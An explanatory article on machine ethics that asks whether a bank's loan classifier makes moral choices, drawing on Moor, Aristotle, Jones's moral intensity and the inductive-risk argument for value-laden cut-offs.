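# What counts as a morally loaded choice made by a machine

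## Machine ethics and supervised classifiers

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave ethically, and of whether anyone can or should do so. It needs a way to tell which of the things machines do are moral matters. When a bank's program refuses a woman a loan, she may lose a house, or she may avoid a debt she could not have carried. One natural description is that the machine turned her down, which makes the refusal a moral choice by the machine. Another is that the machine only calculated a number, and the bank turned her down because it had decided in advance how to act on such numbers.

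Whether a machine has made a morally loaded choice depends partly on what a moral choice is and partly on what the program does. On one common definition, a moral choice is voluntary, made for reasons, and able to harm or benefit others. The programs in question are usually supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to assign new cases to categories. Similar programs sort emergency calls and social media posts.

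### Where machine ethics came from

The phrase "machine ethics" goes back to *A Question of Responsibility*, a magazine article by the science writer M. Mitchell Waldrop (1987). The article retold how the young Isaac Asimov grew tired of stories in which robots destroyed their makers and gave his own robots three built-in laws. Waldrop thought that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers intended it, and that people might therefore need a theory and practice of machine ethics.

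A research field formed around the phrase "machine ethics" in 2005, at a symposium of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI names Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen as the symposium's co-chairs. The Andersons aimed to create a machine that follows an ideal ethical principle, or a set of them, when it chooses among possible actions. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) quotes a more modest definition, in which the field is "concerned with the consequences of machine behavior toward human users and other machines". A loan program easily fits this definition, but it is much less clear that it falls under the Andersons' aim.

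Early builders of ethical machines mostly used logic. One author, whose paper the organisers had rejected, complained in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that every paper on implementation used logic except Marcello Guarini's, which described how a neural network could learn ethics from labelled examples. The author was an interested party, but if the complaint is accurate, supervised learning was there at the start as a way of getting ethics into a machine. Nobody was asking about the ethics of the classifiers that banks already ran.

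The philosopher James Moor supplied the vocabulary that the field still uses. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), distinguishes:

- Ethical-impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
- Implicit ethical agents, which have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine has to hand over the right sum, and its makers build it so that it does.
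- Explicit ethical agents, which can process ethical information about many kinds of situation and work out what to do, even where principles conflict. Asimov's fictional robots, which consult their three laws before acting, are of this kind.
- Full ethical agents, which make ethical judgements and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard case.

Moor wants the field to aim for explicit ethical agents. An explicit agent acts from ethics, whereas an implicit one, such as a cash machine, only acts in accordance with it. Machines may never be full ethical agents, but he thinks that to stop at implicit ones is "to be content with too little". He allows that one machine can belong to several kinds, and Moor (2007) adds in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be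 only a matter of degree.

The loan program is an ethical-impact agent on any reading. If its engineers left out the applicant's sex because they thought using it would be unfair, the program is arguably an implicit ethical agent too. It is not an explicit one, since nothing in it represents fairness, need or desert. These classifications don't settle whether the program chose anything. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that Moor sorts machines by their ethical features without defining a moral agent, and they doubt that an autopilot, their own example of an implicit ethical agent, is clearly an agent at all.

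### How the loan program works

The bank begins with its records of past borrowers. Engineers call the facts it has about each borrower from the time of the application features. These might include the share of income spent on debts, the number of payments missed in the previous two years, and the years spent in the current job. Each record also has a label, "repaid" or "defaulted", for how the loan ended. Somebody has to decide what counts as a default, for instance three months without a payment. That choice is fairly uncontroversial here. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, contrasts spam, where people roughly agree on the labels, with hiring, where a "good" employee might be the one who sells most or the one who is never late.

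Next comes training. The designers pick the features and the categories, but, as Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018), in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, explain, they do not write the rule that connects the two. A learning algorithm generates it from the examples. In one of the simplest methods, logistic regression, the rule multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant to get a total z, and squeezes z into a number between 0 and 1:

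score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The algorithm starts from arbitrary weights and computes a score for every past borrower. It then adds up a penalty of −log(score) for each borrower who defaulted and −log(1 − score) for each who repaid, so a very low score for someone who defaulted adds a large penalty. The algorithm shifts the weights slightly to reduce the total penalty and repeats the process until the total stops falling.

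Suppose, with made-up numbers, that training ends here:

z = −3 + 4 × (debt share) + 0.8 × (missed payments) − 0.1 × (years in job)

The applicant spends 40% of her income on debts, has missed one payment and has held her job for four years. So z = −3 + 1.6 + 0.8 − 0.4 = −1, and her score is about 0.27. The bank reads this as a 27% chance that she will default. Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini caution that although people can informally think of such a score as a probability, it need not formally be one.

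Finally, the program compares the score with a cut-off, say 0.20, that the bank set before it put the system into use. Her score is higher, so the program puts her in the "default" category and the bank's software prints a refusal letter. Without the one missed payment, her score would have been about 0.14 and she would have got the loan. Raising the cut-off would mean fewer refusals of people who would have repaid, but more loans to people who default. The training data alone cannot determine where the cut-off should be.

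Engineers estimate how often the program errs by running it on labelled cases kept out of its training. The estimate holds for new applicants only if they come from the same sort of population. Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini give the example of a pregnancy test that is tested on teenagers and then used on middle-aged women, for whom its error rates may well be different. Banks have a lasting version of this problem because their records show how loans ended only for people who got them. Applicants whom the bank refused have no label, so the learning algorithm gets no information on how they would have done.

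Labels can also record people's decisions. Unlike "defaulted", which describes what a borrower did, "admitted" describes what a selector did, so a classifier trained on such labels predicts selectors' decisions, including the bad ones. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that used a program in the 1980s to sort applications, with earlier admission files as the training data. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the staff who made the earlier selections had done so.

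### Prediction, decision, action and verdict

The sentence "The computer refused her" combines several things that can each go right or wrong separately. The technical and legal literature can also be unclear, because writers use the word "decision" for different stages. Zuiderveen Borgesius uses it for any output of a computational procedure, including a spam filter's. Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini allow that a classifier's output might count as a decision, since it results from choosing among categories. They distinguish it from the "consequential decision" that a person usually makes afterwards, as when a program classifies a tumour as malignant and a doctor then orders further screening.

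*On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, 2023) separates prediction and decision in the way most useful for the loan case, by treating them as two functions. The first takes a person's features X and returns an estimate of something unknown, Ŷ = f(X). The second takes that estimate and returns a decision, D = d(Ŷ), which in nearly all real cases also depends on other parameters. For a bank, these include the interest rate and the business strategy. So two banks could buy the same model, get 0.27 for the same woman, and make different decisions about whether to lend to her.

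An action and a moral verdict complete the set.

| | In the loan case | One way it can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | A score of 0.27, read as her chance of default | Far more or far fewer than 27% of such borrowers default |
| Decision | Settling on refusal, given the score, the cut-off and the bank's terms | The refusal treats her unfairly, or loses the bank a good customer |
| Action | Sending the letter and withholding the money | The letter goes to the wrong applicant |
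| Moral verdict | "It was wrong to refuse her" | Refusing her was in fact permissible |

An accurate prediction can lead to an unfair decision. For example, a loan applicant may have missed a payment while she was in hospital, and the bank ought to have made allowance for that even though people with her record do default at the predicted rate. A poor prediction can be harmless if nobody acts on it. No step of the program produces a moral verdict. The applicant or a journalist might reach one, and the bank's managers may have reached one when they approved the system.

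Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz conclude from this split that a prediction model as such cannot be the reason for unfairness, because unfairness lies in what happens to people, and that depends on how somebody uses the prediction. On their account, COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants on the risk that they will reoffend, creates racial discrimination only when judges act on the scores. This seems right for a score that nobody uses. It helps less with the loan program, where the same software computes 0.27, compares it with 0.20 and prints the letter. They acknowledge that a fully automated system may combine prediction and decision, but keep the distinction because it is conceptually useful. I agree that it is useful, but it does not show that machines only predict. In the loan case, the machine goes from score to refusal under a rule that people laid down, and it is not obvious whether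 to attribute that step to the machine or to them.

### Moral stakes and moral verdicts

Some classifiers output moral verdicts. They are trained on descriptions of acts labelled with words such as "wrong" or "acceptable". Delphi, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) present in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, outputs moral judgements. *Values, Ethics, Morals?* (2023), a survey of moral concepts in research on language processing, separates models that serve as ethical advisors from models that make ethical judgements. Models in both categories mostly learn from descriptive data, but their outputs are supposed to be normative.

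A verdict classifier and a loan classifier can work the same way, using features, labels, training and a score. An output is a moral verdict because of what its label means, whereas its moral stakes, the possible harms and benefits to others, depend on what follows from it in the world. An output can have either property without the other. If the bank runs its program on twenty-year-old files to train new staff, the outputs have almost no moral stakes. A model that labels "breaking a promise to a friend" as wrong delivers a moral verdict even if it runs on a researcher's laptop and nobody will read the result. A system that removed posts because it had labelled them immoral would have both properties. The hiring case is harder to classify, since "good employee" sounds like an evaluation but in practice may stand for a sales figure.

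In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) describe a program that watches patients through a camera, infers their blood sugar and offers them insulin when the level reaches a fixed threshold. They say the program plainly makes ethically consequential decisions but exhibits ethical reasoning only to an insignificant degree. They judge ethical reasoning by the difficulty of the problem the machine has to solve, given its inputs. Inferring blood sugar from video is hard, but it is a factual problem, and applying the rule "if the level reaches T, offer insulin" is trivial. They contrast this program with a healthcare robot that has to infer from examples when the duty to protect a patient's health outweighs the duty to respect her autonomy.

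By that measure the loan program belongs with the insulin monitor. Its only difficulty is forecasting default, and comparing the forecast with the 0.20 cut-off is trivial. Choosing the cut-off was a hard ethical problem, but the bank's staff had to solve it, and they gave the machine the answer as a number.

Jiang and colleagues observe that systems with millions of users already make decisions loaded with moral implications, and they take this to pose the challenge of teaching machines moral sense. The observation is about what is at stake in those decisions, and it would take a good deal more argument to show that machines need to be able to tell right from wrong.

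### What the field has studied

Machine ethicists often motivate their work with ordinary decision systems but then study other kinds of systems. Tolmeijer and colleagues open their survey with jobs that machines are taking over, including those of credit assessor, driver, doctor and soldier. But they include only papers that focus mainly on ethical behaviour and describe a system explicitly sensitive to ethical variables, which rules out nearly every credit-scoring model in use. They kept 37 of roughly 700 results from eight databases, and following up related work brought the total to 49 papers describing 48 machines.

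The most recent survey, *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025), states its scope more openly. It focuses on explicit ethical agents, Moor's third kind, and reviews systems that draw on Kant's categorical imperative, the laws of war, traffic law, utilitarian calculations or moral judgements collected from the public in surveys. Its taxonomy includes supervised learning as one technique by which a machine can reach ethical decisions. It calls algorithmic fairness and bias relevant to socially responsible AI but leaves both out and refers readers to another survey.

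These surveys are weaker evidence than they look of what the field as a whole has done. Tolmeijer and colleagues searched for phrases such as "machine ethics" and "artificial morality", so they would have missed a paper on fair lending that never used them. The surveys do show where people who call their work machine ethics draw its boundary, and that boundary is defensible. Cave and colleagues distinguish machines that function in an ethically acceptable way, which they call ethically aligned, from machines with a capacity for ethical reasoning. They argue that any branch of engineering should aim for the first, and that machine ethics in the narrow sense is distinctive because it pursues the second as a means to the first.

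Loan classifiers have mostly been studied in research on algorithmic fairness, which concerns the effects of prediction-based decisions on individuals and groups. Its tools are mostly statistical. One standard criterion, independence, requires a bank to accept the same share of applicants from each group. Another, separation, requires equal acceptance rates across groups among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would not. Several of the criteria are mathematically incompatible, so somebody has to choose between them, and Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz remark that the machine learning literature does not systematically connect them to philosophical accounts of justice. A researcher can test the bank's program against all of these criteria without taking a view on whether the program chose to refuse anyone.

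## What makes a choice a moral one

Judging whether the bank's program chose to refuse the woman, and whether the refusal was a moral choice, requires an account of moral choice that works for people. Under the working definition, a moral choice is voluntary, made for reasons, and able to harm or benefit others. The first two conditions go back to Aristotle. The third comes from the management scholar Thomas Jones, who tried to explain in *Ethical Decision Making by Individuals in Organizations* (1991) why people at work take some moral problems more seriously than others.

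### Aristotle on the voluntary and on choice

Aristotle begins his account in *Nicomachean Ethics* by observing that people praise and blame voluntary acts but pardon, and sometimes pity, involuntary ones. He considers an act involuntary if it comes about through compulsion or ignorance. An act is compelled, in the strict sense, when its cause lies outside the person and the person contributes nothing to it, as when wind carries someone away.

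Threats don't amount to compulsion in this sense. Suppose a tyrant will kill a man's parents and children unless the man does something shameful, or a captain throws his cargo overboard to save his crew in a storm. Aristotle calls such acts mixed because nobody would choose them for their own sake, but he counts them as closer to voluntary because the agent moves his own limbs and could refrain at the time. The agent may deserve pardon, or even praise if he endured something shameful for a great enough end. So an act done under pressure can still be judged morally, though the pressure usually changes the judgment.

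This test may be hard to apply neutrally. Experimental philosophers have found that people are less likely to say someone was forced to do something if they think the act was wrong. If so, people who try to decide whether an act was voluntary before judging it morally may already be relying on a moral judgment.

Only some kinds of ignorance make an act involuntary. A man acts involuntarily if he doesn't know whom he is acting on, what instrument he is using, or what the result will be, and regrets what he did. Aristotle's examples include someone who set off a catapult when he only wanted to show how it worked, and someone who gives a person a drink to save him and kills him instead. A man who knows all the particulars but doesn't know that killing is wrong has no such excuse, and people blame him for his ignorance. They also blame ignorance that a person could have avoided. Aristotle notes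 that some legislators doubled the penalties for drunken offenders, who could have stayed sober. An act is voluntary, then, when it originates in an agent who knows the particular circumstances.

Aristotle treats choice as narrower than voluntary action. He thinks that children and animals act voluntarily, as do adults on the spur of the moment, but that none of them is choosing. He defines choice as "deliberate desire of things in our own power". He distinguishes it from appetite and anger, because animals have those too, from wish, because people can wish for immortality but can't choose it, and from opinion, because opinions are true or false while choices are good or bad.

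Deliberation on this account starts from an end and works backwards. A doctor takes health as the end and doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. He considers what would bring health about, then what would bring that about, until he reaches something he can do now, which becomes his first action. If he arrives at something impossible, such as a treatment nobody can pay for, he abandons that approach.

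A choice can be made for reasons without deliberation. A driver who brakes because a child has run into the road brakes for a reason, though she had no time to deliberate, and most people would want her braking to be open to moral assessment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* notes that people's thinking, including their moral thinking, is often not explicit. So it seems better to require only that something counted in favour of the act for the agent, whether or not she consciously thought it through.

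### The three conditions

For Jones, a moral issue is present where a person's actions, when freely performed, may harm or benefit others. "Freely performed" covers roughly what Aristotle means by voluntary. Jones has no separate condition about reasons, so the working definition is slightly stricter than his. In full:

- **The choice is voluntary.** The agent could have refrained and knows roughly what she is doing. This excludes a sneeze, even if it gives another passenger the flu. A sneeze does originate inside the person, so an internal cause is not enough. She must also be able to hold back.
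- **The agent makes it for reasons.** A sleepwalker unlocks his front door and the dog runs into the road. His movements are organised, and they get the door open, but nothing counted for him in favour of opening it. (He doesn't know what he is doing either, so he arguably fails the voluntariness condition too. Thomas Aquinas has a cleaner case in the man who scratches his beard while thinking about something else. He could stop if he noticed, but he isn't doing it for a reason.)
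- **It may harm or benefit others.** A woman alone at home with a game of solitaire chooses every move, sometimes after long thought. Nobody else will be better or worse off for where she puts the black ten.

These exclusions apply to particular choices, not to kinds of behaviour. A passenger who feels a sneeze coming can turn her head, and if she doesn't bother, that is voluntary. The sleepwalker may have known for years what he does at night and still left the key in the door. If the solitaire player is supposed to be watching a toddler in the bath, her decision to play another round is a moral choice, although her decision about the black ten still isn't. So it matters which choice one is asking about, and this will also be true of programs, which can go through many steps to produce one output.

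### "Moral" in the sense of "open to moral assessment"

A landlord who evicts a tenant out of spite makes a moral choice under the definition, because he acts freely, has a reason (a bad one), and harms somebody. "Moral" here means "open to moral assessment", and its opposite is "nonmoral". The word also commonly means "good", with "immoral" as its opposite, and the landlord's choice is not moral in that sense. Lander University's *What is a Moral Issue?*, a page for an ethics course, warns that many people mistakenly assume a moral issue must involve a wrong action, when it might equally involve something good. For example, returning a lost wallet is as much a moral choice as keeping it.

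Jones uses both senses. His "moral issue" is neutral, but his "ethical decision" is a term of approval because he defines it as a decision that is legal and morally acceptable to the larger community. He admits that this definition is imprecise and relativistic. It would make a decision to return an escaped slave ethical in a community that approved of slavery. The working definition avoids this problem because it doesn't classify choices as right or wrong.

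In the neutral sense, saying that a machine makes moral choices neither praises the machine nor implies that it has a conscience, though people often hear it that way. When Jiang and colleagues call the decisions of deployed systems loaded with moral implications, they leave open whether the decisions are good. If the loan program's refusals are moral choices, so are its approvals, including those that turn out well.

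### Whether nearly every choice is a moral one

The condition about others covers a great many choices. A Lander University course uses nearly the same definition, except that it also counts help or harm to oneself, and the definition's writer accepts that it may well make every decision a matter of some ethical concern. A drug user who claims to hurt nobody else still affects his supplier, his friends and his family. Accidents also count if somebody's decisions led to them. But a definition that covers everything anyone does can't distinguish refusing a loan from ordering lunch, which is the kind of distinction a definition in machine ethics was meant to make.

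The roboticist Matthias Scheutz takes a similar view of machines in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, arguing that any everyday decision-making situation "can be turned into" a morally charged one, where every option may harm someone. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner starts up with a cat sitting on it, and the frightened cat jumps off and sprains its ankle. A warehouse robot stops suddenly to avoid a worker, who runs into it. In another example, a care robot looks after a patient who wakes in terrible pain and asks for medication. The robot has orders to consult a remote supervisor before giving any, but the connection is down, so it must either disobey its orders or leave her in pain.

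These examples support the claim that almost any task could come to involve a risk of harm in unlucky enough circumstances, and designers can't foresee all of those circumstances. This doesn't mean that the vacuum cleaner faces a moral choice each time it crosses an empty carpet. Similarly, a host choosing between soup and salad isn't normally making a life-and-death decision, even though any guest might choke.

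A ladybird in the same vacuum cleaner's path is a smaller but harder case. The machine could run over it, steer round it or chase it away. Ordinary models can't take the insect into account, although developers have tried to equip a prototype with an ethics module that does. If it is wrong to kill animals without a reason, this seems to be a moral matter, and a person who saw the ladybird and vacuumed it up anyway would be making a small moral choice. But that assumes a ladybird is one of the "others" in Jones's definition, and his wording leaves that open. Many people would count the cat but not the ladybird, and some who would count the ladybird would have no qualms about killing a spider.

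One way to narrow the condition is to compare the options' effects with one another. Nodding and saying "yes" both affect the person who asked the question, but usually in the same way, so the choice between them has no moral importance. The comparison has to be made person by person. If a surgeon has one kidney and two equally ill patients, the total benefit may be the same whichever patient she picks, but each patient's outcome depends on her choice.

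It would also be hard to set a minimum likelihood of harm. *Ethics for Robots* (2018), a book by the philosopher Derek Leben that *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cites on this point, notes that some actions are only likely to cause harm, and it isn't clear how likely is likely enough. A minimum based on likelihood alone could also exclude a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a thousand people while including a fifty-fifty chance of making somebody wait an extra minute, though only the first deserves much thought. Multiplying the size of a harm by its probability ranks these risks correctly, since the first amounts to one expected death, but there would still be no natural place to put the minimum. Legislators pick one for their own purposes, as in European data protection law's rules on automated decisions that significantly affect people. For a definition,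 it seems more sensible to accept that moral choices vary enormously in importance and to find a way of grading them.

### Grading cases by moral intensity

Jones had such a scheme. Moores, Smith and Limayem (2018) explain in *Putting the Pieces Back Together* that he objected to earlier models of ethical decision-making because they couldn't distinguish releasing a dangerous product from pilfering office supplies. The models described the stages a decision-maker goes through but not the features of the issue. Jones called these features, taken together, moral intensity, and listed six. Here they are for one refusal by the loan program and one recommendation by a program that suggests films.

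| Factor | Loan refusal | Film recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Magnitude of consequences: the sum of the harms or benefits | She may lose a house, or avoid a ruinous debt | A good or a dull evening |
| Social consensus: how far people agree that the act is bad or good | Wide agreement that unfair refusals are bad, much less on which ones are unfair | Few people think of a poor suggestion as wrong at all |
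| Probability of effect: how likely the act is to happen and to have the expected result | She certainly gets no money from this bank, though another may lend | She may well ignore it |
| Temporal immediacy: how soon the effects begin | At once for the refusal, perhaps years later for a default it prevented | The same evening |
| Proximity: how near the decision-maker feels to those affected | The bank's staff may never meet her | The film company's staff never will |
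| Concentration of effect: how few people share a given total of harm or benefit | One household | One viewer, with a tiny effect |

The loan refusal ranks well above the film recommendation on magnitude and probability, and the other factors do little to change the order, as one would expect. The film recommender still has a place on the scale because its choices do affect people. Individual recommendations can rank much higher than the one in the table. A program that suggests a violent film to a six-year-old, or one film after another about suicide to somebody who is depressed, may do real harm.

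The result is less clear if one grades whole systems. If the recommender wastes ten minutes for each of six million viewers, the total is a million hours, or about 114 years of human life. On magnitude alone, that would outrank many refused loans. Jones's concentration factor lowers the ranking because the loss is spread so thinly. How much it should do so is a disputed question in moral philosophy. Some people would add up the small losses, while others think that no number of wasted minutes equals a lost home. Jones gives no weights for combining the factors, so the scheme can't settle the dispute.

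A more serious problem with using the scheme this way is that Jones wanted to explain how people respond to moral issues, and some of his factors have more to do with the response than with the stakes. A loan officer may feel worse about refusing an applicant in person than about refusing one they never meet, but the refusal does the same damage. Social consensus has a similar drawback. Moores and colleagues give the example of bribing an official, which people condemn more in some countries than in others. So a low score for proximity or consensus may only mean that nobody will notice the harm, and automated decisions tend to put distance between the people who set them up and the people they affect. Magnitude, probability and concentration are therefore the most useful factors for grading moral stakes. Immediacy matters mainly because later effects are less certain and leave more time to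 put things right.

Researchers have also disagreed over whether the six factors are separate. Some have reduced them to three. Moores and colleagues found that splitting moral intensity up made no significant difference to their results, and they take this to confirm that it is a single thing. The scheme is still widely used. Craft and Shannon used it in *An examination of the 2012–2022 empirical ethical decision‐making literature* to help organise 388 findings from 85 articles on decisions in business. These findings concern how people make decisions, so they can't show that the factors measure what is morally at stake.

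### Choices that the definition may miss

The definition may also be too narrow, because it excludes anything a person owes to herself. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, would have no moral choices to make, although some philosophers would say he ought to develop his courage and not drink himself to death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* reports that some people think morality by definition governs only dealings between people, while others think that claim needs an argument. A later edition of the entry adds that even if every moral agent would accept a code of prudence, that alone would not make prudence part of morality.

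The exclusion leaves out little that matters for machines, since hardly anybody thinks that a loan program has duties to itself. But, surprisingly, it also means that delegating a private choice can give it moral stakes. When a woman picks a film for herself or decides how much to bet, she may be the only person affected, and the definition then counts her choice as nonmoral. If a program makes the choice for her, it affects someone other than the chooser, so the condition about others applies. This seems right, because a friend who places bets for her has to consider her interests in a way that she, on this view, does not.

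Another group of cases involves wrongs that may harm nobody. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg discusses these in connection with "morals offenses", a traditional class of crimes that includes adultery and prostitution. He points out that if all immoral conduct harmed society, the law could prohibit it just to prevent harm, and enforcing morality would raise no special problem. The problem becomes acute if some immoral conduct is harmless. Many readers will think that several of the traditional offences aren't wrong, so they make poor examples of harmless wrongs. A better example is a hospital clerk who reads his neighbour's medical file out of curiosity, tells nobody and never treats her any differently. He seems to have wronged her, although her life goes just as it would have anyway.

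A defender of the definition can reply that the clerk did harm his neighbour, because she has an interest in her privacy whether or not she finds out. The definition then covers the case, but "harm" now includes any setback to anything a person has a stake in, which worsens the problem of the definition being too broad. Alternatively, the definition could include wronging people as well as harming them. This would make it more accurate but less useful as a first test, since one would need to know what wrongs people to know which choices are moral. The difference between harming and wronging will seldom matter for classifiers used in lending, where refusals have plain effects. It matters more for a program that goes through people's photographs or messages and leads to no action.

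Deciding not to act is also a choice. Aristotle observes that anyone who is able to do a thing is also able to leave it undone, so a lifeguard who decides to stay in his chair has made a choice. Scheutz reaches the same point by trying to repair a simple robot that follows the rule "in situation S, do A". When A turns out to be impermissible, the designers add a check that blocks impermissible actions. Now the robot may stand still, which can also be wrong, as when somebody needs help. So they prohibit inaction too, and then discover situations in which every option is prohibited. Many of a classifier's outputs also amount to inaction, though usually less obviously, as when a program that sorts emergency calls labels one "not urgent" and no ambulance goes out.

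Omissions are harder to classify when nobody decided on them. A man who never notices the smoke from his neighbour's kitchen hasn't chosen to ignore it, but he may still be to blame if he ought to have been paying attention. Habits raise a similar problem. A driver who never checks her blind spot doesn't choose to take the risk each time she changes lanes. Aristotle argues that such people became careless by living carelessly and could have lived otherwise, just as a man who has thrown a stone can't take it back but could have kept hold of it. This makes the habit voluntary even where the single act no longer feels like a choice. Good habits can often qualify as moral choices more directly. A driver who checks her mirrors without thinking still does it for safety, and would give that reason if asked. If we trace a trained program's behaviour back as Aristotle does with habits, we arrive at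 choices that people made.

### Whether the decider must see the choice as moral

Jones says explicitly that people can make moral decisions without recognising that moral issues are at stake, and he wrote partly to explain why they miss them. He built on the psychologist James Rest's model of moral behaviour, whose four components are, in order, recognition, judgement, motivation and the character to follow through.

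Ann Tenbrunsel and Kristin Smith-Crowe, in *Ethical Decision Making* (2008), reserve the term "moral decision-making" for cases in which the decider is aware that the decision has a moral side. They call it amoral decision-making when someone treats the same question purely as a business matter. Either process can have an ethical or unethical result, so a manager who thinks only about costs may do something wrong without intending to, or something right by luck.

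This fits some real cases well. Dennis Gioia, Ford's recall coordinator in the 1970s, did not press for a recall when the company was getting reports of Pintos catching fire after rear-end collisions. Looking back in 1992, he asked, "Why didn't I see the gravity of the problem and its ethical overtones?" If he was only applying the usual recall criteria, a psychologist describing his thinking has good reason not to call it moral reasoning. The distinction also matters in practice, because people who don't see a moral issue need different ethics training from people who see it and do wrong anyway.

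Gioia still seems to have faced a moral choice, since his own question presupposes that the ethical overtones were there for him to see. On Aristotle's account of ignorance, a person has to know the particular facts, such as that the cars were catching fire, to act voluntarily, but he doesn't have to know that the act is wrong. If he did, the most callous people would make the fewest moral choices, and someone could escape moral assessment by never thinking about morality.

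The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral agents* distinguishes agents, which may include young children and animals, from moral agents, who must also be capable of conforming to at least some of morality's demands. On the weakest reading of this requirement, an agent only needs to be able to obey a rule such as "stealing is wrong", even if it does so purely out of prudence. An agent can have this capacity without recognising that a particular choice is a moral one. Moores and colleagues found that recognition was no longer significant in their model once they accounted for moral intensity, which strongly triggered moral judgement. This may mean that people respond to the features of a situation without first labelling it as moral, though a finding about how people make decisions can't determine how moral choices should be defined.

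The awareness condition would rule out many machines. The loan program would make no moral decisions, even if many people lost their homes, because nothing in it represents fairness or need. The same would be true of almost every classifier in commercial use. The main candidates would be Moor's explicit ethical agents, which process ethical information, but they would qualify only if such processing amounts to awareness, which many philosophers would deny. Even Delphi might not qualify, because it labels other people's acts as wrong but doesn't treat its own labeling as an act that could be wrong.

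Suppose two banks use programs that refuse the same applicants, but one program first flags some of the files it refuses as raising a question of fairness. On the awareness view, only that program could be making moral decisions. This difference matters to someone who studies how machines process ethical considerations, but it does not help the refused applicants or a regulator deciding which outputs to examine. Tenbrunsel and Smith-Crowe could still call both sets of refusals unethical, since on their view an amoral process can have an unethical result. But anyone who used awareness to decide which programs raise moral questions would give banks a reason to buy the program that never flags anything.

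## The value judgement in a classifier's cut-off

The bank can't tell from its records of past borrowers whether 0.20 is the right cut-off, because the records don't show how many good customers it should be willing to turn away to avoid one bad loan. Philosophers of science argued about this kind of choice long before banks used classifiers, because scientists also have to decide when incomplete evidence is good enough.

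### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that ethical judgements are part of scientific method itself, and don't affect science only when scientists choose a problem or fail to keep their biases out of the laboratory. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence ever completely verifies one. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Most people would want to be much surer about the drug. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be that no uncontrollable chain reaction would occur before they set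 off the first atomic bomb, and whether they ever framed the question that way.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later gave the risk of such mistakes the name "inductive risk". Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, applies the idea to classifiers that sort cases into two categories. For the loan program, where a "positive" is someone the program classes as a future defaulter, the argument goes like this:

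1. The program produces a score, but the bank either lends or refuses, so something has to turn the score into a yes or a no.
2. Every cut-off trades false positives, who are people the bank refuses although they would have repaid, against false negatives, who get a loan and default.
3. Which trade is right depends on how bad each kind of error is.
4. How bad an error is is a question of value, and the training data can't answer it.

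So nobody can justify a cut-off without a value judgement, and each classification that the program makes depends on the cut-off.

A bank could try to avoid the first step by lending to everyone and charging riskier borrowers more. It would then have to set a schedule of interest rates instead of one cut-off, and decide how much extra a borrower should pay for a default that may never happen. It would presumably still refuse borrowers above some level of risk. The second step would fail for a classifier that perfectly separated defaulters from repayers, but no credit model does that.

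### From costs to a cut-off

Once someone has assigned a cost to each type of error, the best cut-off can be calculated. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the derivation. Let p be the applicant's chance of default, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, with correct decisions costing nothing.

If the bank refuses her, it makes a mistake only if she would have repaid, which has a chance of 1 − p. The expected cost of refusing is therefore (1 − p) × C_FP. If the bank lends, it makes a mistake only if she defaults, so the expected cost of lending is p × C_FN. Refusing is at least as cheap as lending when

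(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP ≤ p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the bank should refuse when p is at or above the cut-off

t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, since doubling both leaves t where it was.

Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the bank 1 in lost profit and an unpaid loan costs it 9. Then t = 1/10. If the bank decides to also count the refused applicant's own loss, and values it at 2, a wrongful refusal costs 3 in total and t = 3/12. The table shows what happens to an applicant with a 15% risk of default. The last row adds a cost of 3 for the harm a default does to the borrower.

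| Whose losses count | C_FP | C_FN | Cut-off | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost of lending | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The bank's | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 1.35 | Refuse |
| The bank's and the refused applicant's | 3 | 9 | 0.25 | 2.55 | 1.35 | Lend |
| Those, and the defaulting borrower's | 3 | 12 | 0.20 | 2.55 | 1.80 | Lend |

The evidence about the applicant is the same in every row. Whether she gets the loan depends on whose losses the bank counts and how heavily it counts them. Concern for applicants doesn't always favour lending, because a default can ruin the person who defaults. If the bank put that harm above 8, the cut-off would fall below 0.15 and she would lose the loan again, this time for her own good. (The woman with a score of 0.27 gets a refusal in all three rows.)

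The first row comes from counting only the bank's money, which is a value judgement even though the bank's accountants can look up the sums. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that a cost could equally be wasted time or the severity of an illness.

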